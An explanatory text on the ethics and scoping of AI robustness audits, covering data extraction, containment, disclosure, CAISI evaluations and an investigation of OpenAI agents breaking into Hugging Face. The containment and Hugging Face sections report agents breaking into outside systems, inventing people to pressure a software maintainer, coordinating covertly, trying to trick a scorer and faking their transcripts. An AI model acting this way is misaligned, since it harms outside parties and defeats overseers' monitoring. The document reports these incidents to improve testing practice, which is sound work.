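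If a law conflicts with the public interest, *The Menlo Report* leaves researchers some room to break it, but they need an ethically defensible justification and must accept the consequences. The auditor who decrypted the hospital's file can't justify doing so by pointing to the dangerous instruction, because finding it was luck. Beforehand, the auditor knew only that the classifier made more mistakes on dark skin and that nobody could explain why, so the decryption was defensible only if that was reason enough.

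### Memorised data, live systems and physical products

A tester who extracts personal data from a language model's training set can't ask the people it describes for consent in advance, because the tester doesn't know who they are until the model outputs the data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than ten thousand examples of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in queries. They automatically compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. With a check like this, a tester can report how much a model leaks without publishing anyone's personal data.

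Instead of extracting as many memorised passages as possible, a tester can estimate the total from a sample, though the estimate may be far too low. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion word pieces with an open model, GPT-Neo 6B, and found about 591,000 different memorised passages. From the rate at which new ones appeared, they estimated that the model would produce at least 3.6 million. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million. If an estimate of 3.6 million is enough to persuade the owner to act, a tester has no good reason to collect the rest. The tester should keep the sample secure and delete it after others have had a reasonable time to check the work.

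A test on a live system can interfere with other people's use of it. The hospital's auditor should work on a separate computer from the one doctors rely on, and keep test photographs out of patients' records. Someone testing a hosted chatbot usually can't get a separate copy, but can spread the queries out and stop if the service slows down. *The Menlo Report* compares the risks of research with what people experience in ordinary use. By that standard, a few thousand questions to a major chatbot are harmless, but the same number sent overnight to a small charity's advice service might stop someone who needs help from getting through.

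A mistake in testing a physical product may injure someone. A researcher who wants to know whether a car misreads an altered road sign must not put the sign on a public road, where other drivers will pass it. The researcher can first feed recorded images to the car's software in a laboratory. If that doesn't answer the question, the researcher can test the car on a closed track, with someone ready to stop it and only people who have agreed to the risk present. For the same reason, a tester should use a medical device that no patient needs and have it checked before it returns to service.

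### Containing the model under test

An owner's permission doesn't protect bystanders, as several tests in 2026 showed. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents based on seven models. As a trusted partner of the developers, it could switch off their filters against misuse, and it deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

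The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped the runs within an hour. No dedicated system had been monitoring the runs live.

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed had a different cause. Irregular, a company that builds test environments, had supplied one with a working internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding between the companies, Anthropic told the models that there wasn't one. In six runs, models got into the systems of three organisations. One organisation's database held several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July. It tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July.

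Those six runs were among 141,006 that the company reviewed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before the incidents, the company had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saw the lack of monitoring as the common failure in the summer's incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment good science but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. OpenAI objected that AISI had tested under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". That is a fair caveat when estimating the danger to ordinary users, and AISI gave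 it too, but it doesn't excuse the tester, because the maintainer had to deal with malicious code regardless of the test conditions.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to isolate the test environment, normally without internet access, and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to state which targets and actions are allowed, use a monitor that ends any run that goes beyond them, and confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task tend to look for other routes. Some of AISI's prompts had wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also broke the limits in some runs where a permitted solution existed. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and made similar changes. By 1 October, AISI could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building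 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The owner of an open-weight model may not impose such rules on testers who download it, and testers can also remove the model's safety training. Containment is then entirely the tester's responsibility. Testers who can't isolate and monitor an agent should test the model without tools, by asking it questions.

Testers also need to tell the people they have harmed. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular's account left out the total number of incidents and whether anyone had notified the affected outsiders. Irregular wrote that it had no evidence that its customers' systems had been breached, but those customers were AI companies, not the organisations the models had broken into. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to prepare a list of contacts before they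 start. If they can't reach everyone, they should notify a service provider that can act on users' behalf. AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where its agents had been active, and worked with it to warn users and remove what the agents had left behind.

### Whom to tell about a flaw

The hospital's auditor should tell the hospital first, because the hospital can stop using the classifier the same day. The auditor should tell the software company next, since only the company can repair the classifier for everyone. Other hospitals may use it too, and a regulator might know which ones if the auditor doesn't.

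It is harder to find where to report a flaw in a general-purpose model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It counts 46 that acknowledge AI flaws and encourage people to report them, but the most common approach was to leave older policies unchanged. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a tester whose finding affects several companies may have to fill in a different one for each.

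*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre, called for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them between companies. FLARE-AI, an online form with six required fields, is an attempt to provide both. Testers can send the finished report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version and whether the tester reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms don't have separate fields for these details. Testers tried early versions of the form on real flaws, but the researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

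### How long to wait and what to withhold

Nasr and colleagues discovered their attack on ChatGPT on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. This period, a convention from software security, gives a company time to fix a flaw without letting it delay publication forever. Waiting is also risky, because others may find the same flaw. In early August, several people independently found the behaviour behind the attack and discussed it online, though they didn't realise that the text ChatGPT produced was training data. A tester who learns that attackers are already using a flaw should shorten the wait. More time may be reasonable if the owner is making progress and users have some protection in the meantime. The hospital, for example, could have a doctor check every photograph while the company retrains and retests the classifier.

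Some flaws can't be fully fixed. An owner can't fix copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, and classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples still misclassify many of them. Delaying publication of such flaws is useful only if it gives users time to protect themselves. When the delay ends, the tester can publish which versions have the flaw, how often the attack worked and what users can do about it, but withhold the attack code and working examples. Withholding these makes the finding harder for other researchers to check, so the tester should show the full evidence to the owner and at least one independent reviewer.

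If a flaw affects many models, telling one owner and then publishing leaves the others unprepared. Nasr and colleagues shared their findings with the makers of every model they studied, and the ChatGPT attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tested. For a shared flaw, the tester should give all affected owners the same publication date. That date may have to be earlier, because a flaw is harder to keep secret when more companies know about it. A coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help contact the companies.

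Testers also must not keep or pass on certain kinds of evidence. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing or submitting them may be a crime even when the purpose is to report the flaw. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave guidance on this. The FLARE-AI form has a question about such material at the start, and anyone who answers yes is directed to the appropriate authorities instead of filling in a report. A tester should never try to produce these images to prove that a system can. A tester who comes across them should stop the test and contact the authorities without sending copies to the owner or to colleagues.

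## Setting the scope of a third-party robustness audit

Other people act on an audit's findings, so before reporting them the auditor has to work out which conclusions the test can support. The law and the licence restrict what the auditor may do to the model. Ethics may restrict this further, for example by limiting the number of queries sent to a small company's server. The remaining access determines what the auditor can measure, and the threat model determines which attackers the results apply to.

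A claim about robust accuracy (RA) usually has the form

$$\text{RA}(M, D, \Delta) \le p,$$

where $M$ is the exact version of the model, $D$ is the set of test images, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, and $p$ is the share of images that the model still labels correctly after every attack the auditor tried. A different $M$, $D$ or $\Delta$ can give a very different $p$, so the number means little on its own. The bound doesn't depend on who the attacker is, because an adversarial example exists no matter who finds it. The auditor's access mainly affects how close $p$ is to the true figure.

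| Access | Attackers the tester can stand in for | Measurements possible | Strongest claim justified | Claims ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or text | People who see only answers and have no more queries than the tester | Error rates, gaps between groups, label-only and transfer attacks | Robust accuracy is at most *p*, and someone who sees only labels can break the rest | Any lower bound for the model as people use it; resistance to attackers who see more |
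| Scores | Also people who see scores | Adds margins and score-based attacks | The same, with *p* usually closer to the truth | Any such lower bound; resistance to someone with the weights |
| Activations | Few attackers have these without the weights | Adds detectors for lies or hidden information | A detector found a certain behaviour under stated conditions | The model has no hidden behaviour |
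| Gradients | Someone with a stolen copy who only alters inputs | Adds gradient attacks | An upper bound that is probably close to the truth, if very different attacks agree | Proof of robustness |
| Weights | Anyone who keeps to the allowed changes, apart from those with better methods | Adds certificates and fine-tuning | An upper and a lower bound | Robustness to other changes; absence of a planted backdoor |

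A poor attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, but a poor test of a language model's abilities makes the model look less capable than it is. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a public version can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that rate limits may leave a tester with too few results for a firm conclusion. A tester with an ordinary account can therefore report that a model can do something, but has much weaker grounds for reporting that it can't.

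### An X-ray classifier seen only through its labels

Suppose a hospital gives an auditor an encrypted program that labels X-rays "fracture", "no fracture" or "unclear" and returns nothing else. The auditor writes to the company that owns the program and gets no reply. Decrypting the program might be lawful as security research, but the auditor's lawyer isn't sure, so the auditor doesn't decrypt it.

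The assumed attacker can alter an X-ray before it reaches the program and wants the program to return any wrong label. The attacker can change each brightness value by at most 8/255, sees only the labels the program returns, and can make up to 10,000 queries per image.

The auditor collects 1,100 X-rays with known diagnoses, and the program labels 1,000 of them correctly. A label-only attack then changes the label of 120 of those 1,000. At a twentieth of a second per query, the test takes between five and six days, nearly all of it spent on the 880 images whose labels the attack fails to change. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is therefore at most 88%. The test establishes no lower bound above zero, since a better attack might change the other 880 labels too.

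A bad report would put it like this:

> Independent tests found that the X-ray classifier is 88% robust against attack.

This turns an upper bound into a measurement. It also leaves out the limit on the changes, without which "attack" could mean anything from one altered pixel to a different patient's X-ray. Many readers would take 88% as a share of all X-rays, although the auditor had already removed the 100 that the program got wrong. On all 1,100, robust accuracy is at most 880/1,100, or 80%. A better version would be:

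> We tested the copy of the program that the hospital gave us on 2 November 2026. Its file hash is in the appendix. We could see only the labels it returned. Of 1,000 X-rays that the program had labelled correctly, we got it to mislabel 120 without altering any brightness value by more than 8/255, using up to 10,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy on these 1,000 X-rays is therefore at most 88% under this limit and may be much lower. We did not test what an attacker could do with the program's scores or weights.

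The auditor can extend the result to other X-rays if the 1,000 images are a random sample of those the program gets right. In that case, with 95% confidence, the same attack would succeed on between about 10% and 14% of such images. This range accounts only for sampling error. A stronger attack might succeed on more images, and that is probably the larger problem.

The report should also give the number of images whose labels had changed at several query counts. Suppose it was 80 after 5,000 queries and 120 after 10,000. The number was still rising when the auditor stopped, so a longer search would probably have produced a figure well below 88%. Because the file has no query limit and the auditor could keep going for another month, the report should explain why 10,000 was a sensible place to stop.

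More access would change the figures. If the program also returned scores and a score-based attack broke another 190 images, the two attacks together would have broken 310, and the upper bound would fall to 69%. With the weights, the auditor could run a gradient attack, which might bring the total to 450 and lower the upper bound to 55%, and the range calculation described earlier, which might certify 150 images. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 images would then be between 15% and 55%.

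The classifier is the same in all three cases, but it scores highest when the auditor has the least access. A hospital that compares this program's 88% with the 55% of a rival whose owner handed over the weights may well buy the weaker product. An owner who wants a high score therefore has a reason to refuse access. Buyers should compare results only when the auditors had the same access, ran the same attacks, and used the same limits and images.

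### What a scope statement has to contain

Most of the details that the bad report left out belong in a scope statement at the front of the audit. For the X-ray program it might read:

| Item | Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | File hash, version number, date received | The next update may behave differently |
| Access | Ran the file offline and saw labels only; no documents from the owner | Shows which row of the table of claims applies |
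| Threat model | Any wrong label, changes of up to 8/255, attacker sees labels | A result for this attacker may not hold for another |
| Query budget | 10,000 per image, with the number broken at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 | Shows whether the search had levelled off |
| Methods | Names and settings of the attacks, source of the images and how the auditor chose them | Lets someone else repeat the test |
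| Legal constraints | Licence allows contractors to use the program on site; auditor did not decrypt it | Separates attacks that failed from attacks nobody tried |
| Not tested | Rotation, cropping, poor exposure, differences between patient groups, backdoors, the software that feeds images to the program | Stops readers from taking silence as a pass |

If the report mentions no gradient attack, a reader may assume that the auditor tried one and it failed. The auditor can prevent this misunderstanding by stating what was not done for legal reasons, for example "We did not decrypt the file." Legal constraints are probably what auditors are most tempted to leave out, because they can look like an excuse.

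The statement should also name who paid for the audit and record when the auditor contacted the owner and how the owner responded. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should state the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. For the X-ray program, the obvious condition is that the file hash stays the same. If the hospital installs a new version, the 88% figure no longer applies, even if the company describes the update as minor. A hosted model has no hash that an outsider can check, so its auditor can give only the dates of the queries and the service's name for the model.

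Scope statements can be short. The one in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report lists the assessment's aims and its two sources, the centre's own tests and the developer's published results. Naming the sources lets readers check which figures depend on the developer's word.

### Three standards for audits

Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025 as a standard way of reporting evaluations. A card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Goyal and colleagues note that it includes the level and type of access. Audit Cards set no minimum level of access, so an auditor with very little can still fill one in honestly.

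AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions. According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The X-ray auditor could meet all of these without the owner, provided the hospital doesn't interfere. But the standard, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, also requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The program's output labels are enough to establish an upper bound on robust accuracy, but not to support a claim that the program would withstand an attacker who has its weights. The same audit could therefore pass or fail AEF-1 depending on what the auditor sets out to claim. The standard also doesn't help an evaluator get access because,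 as Adan and colleagues point out, it presupposes that the evaluator already has enough.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can offer. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making. At the top level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

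An audit without the owner's cooperation fits this scale poorly. Like an auditor at the higher levels, the X-ray auditor takes nothing on the company's word, but doesn't know how the company trained the program or protects its weights. The levels are for frontier AI auditing in the paper's strict sense, so the auditor shouldn't claim one. Other recommendations in the paper, such as stating the reasoning behind the conclusions, are easy to apply here.

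An Audit Card is the most useful of the three for testers working without the owner's cooperation, because it requires them to disclose their limits but not to overcome them. AEF-1 works well as a check before the test begins. If the planned claim needs more access than the tester has, the tester can change it before running a week of queries.

### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models as part of the government's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate them. These tests compare models from owners who had no part in the work with American models, some of whose owners did help. Not all the published summaries state what access the testers had:

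| Model | Tested | Access to the Chinese model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 2025 | Summary doesn't state it | Behind the best US models, above all in software engineering and cybersecurity |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Summary doesn't state it | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Ran the model on cloud processors | About eight months behind the US frontier |
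| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hosted, before the weights were public | Well below the best US models at cyberattacks |

The 2025 DeepSeek tests measured robustness in two ways. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

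The gap between 94% and 8% is large, but its interpretation depends on how CAISI accessed the models. If CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and queried the American models through their makers' services, it compared a bare model with products that may have had extra filters. That comparison would be fair for a company choosing between the two set-ups, but poor for a researcher asking which model was better trained. The 8% also comes from a single technique, and another might succeed more often.

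The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation shows why it helps to read the results as well as the headline. In the summary, CAISI stresses that the model trails American ones on cybersecurity and software tasks, but its figures also put the model first of seven on one mathematics test, at 93.1%, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8%. The evaluation also found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. The testers had expanded the set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so they warned readers not to compare the two sets of figures.

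For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) described its methods in more detail. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, the same kind of check it later ran on GLM-5.2. It then combined nine benchmarks into one number per model, using a formula from educational testing in which model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j).$$

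Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference between them into a probability. On the published scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

DeepSeek's own report suggested that V4 was about level with models released two months earlier. CAISI, using different benchmarks, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, within a few points of GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The size of the lag therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets, and CAISI weighted its five subjects equally.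 It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. Keeping PortBench private makes it unlikely that any developer trained on the answers, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

The cost comparison is narrower because it includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded the others because they performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. The 2025 evaluation had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best, so CAISI did publish a cost result less favourable to the American side than the earlier one.

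Unequal access is easiest to see in the Kimi K3 tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published preliminary results on 23 July, four days before the date by which the developer, Moonshot AI, had promised to release the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes ran only some of their cybersecurity tests. As in the GLM-5.2 study, the closed American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, which requires the owners' help. Kimi K3's overall score was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' scores were based on more benchmarks.

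These differences could make Kimi K3 look weaker than it is, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals weren't the main obstacle. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which supports the claim that it can. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights, so testers no longer depend on its hosting.

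An auditor that is independent of the owner can still have a stake in the result. When CAISI announced the 2025 findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, said they showed that "American AI dominates". A government agency can measure accurately under such pressure, but readers would want to know about it, as they would about an auditor's fee. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, raised a different concern, citing reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and had been blocked from publishing model assessments. The summary for DeepSeek V4 does leave out censorship, which the two 2025 evaluations covered. Readers can't tell whether the centre withheld the results of those tests or never ran them, which a list of what it hadn't tested would have made clear.

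The centre has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing whether adversaries' systems may contain backdoors. As explained earlier, even access to the weights may not reveal a backdoor.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for asking what auditors give up to get an owner's permission, although it was not a robustness audit. OpenAI's agents had broken in during a test of their hacking skills. No law appears to have forced OpenAI to accept an investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident didn't even trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which covers a narrow set of outcomes such as death, injury and catastrophic risk.

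METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in more detail. Two of the three researchers came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and asked for one of the seven questions. It could remove non-public information, but not a general description of the terms.

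The work was originally planned for two days but took six. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal model that the researchers couldn't query.

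Roughly 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, had set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some had also learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small experiments.

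Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that the researchers couldn't rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them.

The agreement excluded several subjects that the public might care about more than the agents' motives: OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The dates it covered also left out earlier message boards, which agents had used in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation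 "terrifying".

To judge whether permission narrowed the scope, we need to compare it with what the researchers could have done if OpenAI had refused. The best alternative source was Hugging Face, which could have shared records from its own servers. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page account that Hugging Face had published by late July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the number of recovered agent actions at about 17,600. The table compares the two routes, and the last column is a judgement about what such records could show:

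| Question | With OpenAI's permission | With Hugging Face's records only |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Answered | Probably not |
| What were their instructions? | Answered | No |
| What happened, and in what order? | Answered in detail | Only the part on Hugging Face's servers |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Answered from their written reasoning | No |
| Did they hide their actions? | Answered, with some doubt | Only traces left on the servers |
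| Did they work together? | Answered | Some signs of it |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, partly because many tasks were impossible | In part, from the published description of the test |
| How far did the break-in at Hugging Face go? | Excluded | Yes, probably better than from OpenAI's side |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards work? | Excluded | Only that they failed to stop the attack |

Compared with what an uninvited outsider could have studied, permission widened the scope far more than it narrowed it. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the researchers would have had no access to the agents' reasoning and very little evidence about the message board. An uninvited outsider couldn't have investigated most of the excluded subjects either. The exception is the damage at Hugging Face, but the researchers' acceptance of OpenAI's terms didn't stop anyone else from investigating that. The complaint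 that the scope was too narrow is fair if the comparison is with what OpenAI could have allowed, such as a longer period and an assessment of its safeguards.

Working with permission limited what the researchers could publish. OpenAI allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase other passages. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is more than most redacted reports disclose, although readers have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important.

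The effect on the wording is harder to measure. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An uninvited tester has no such relationship to protect, though fear of losing an account can have a similar effect.
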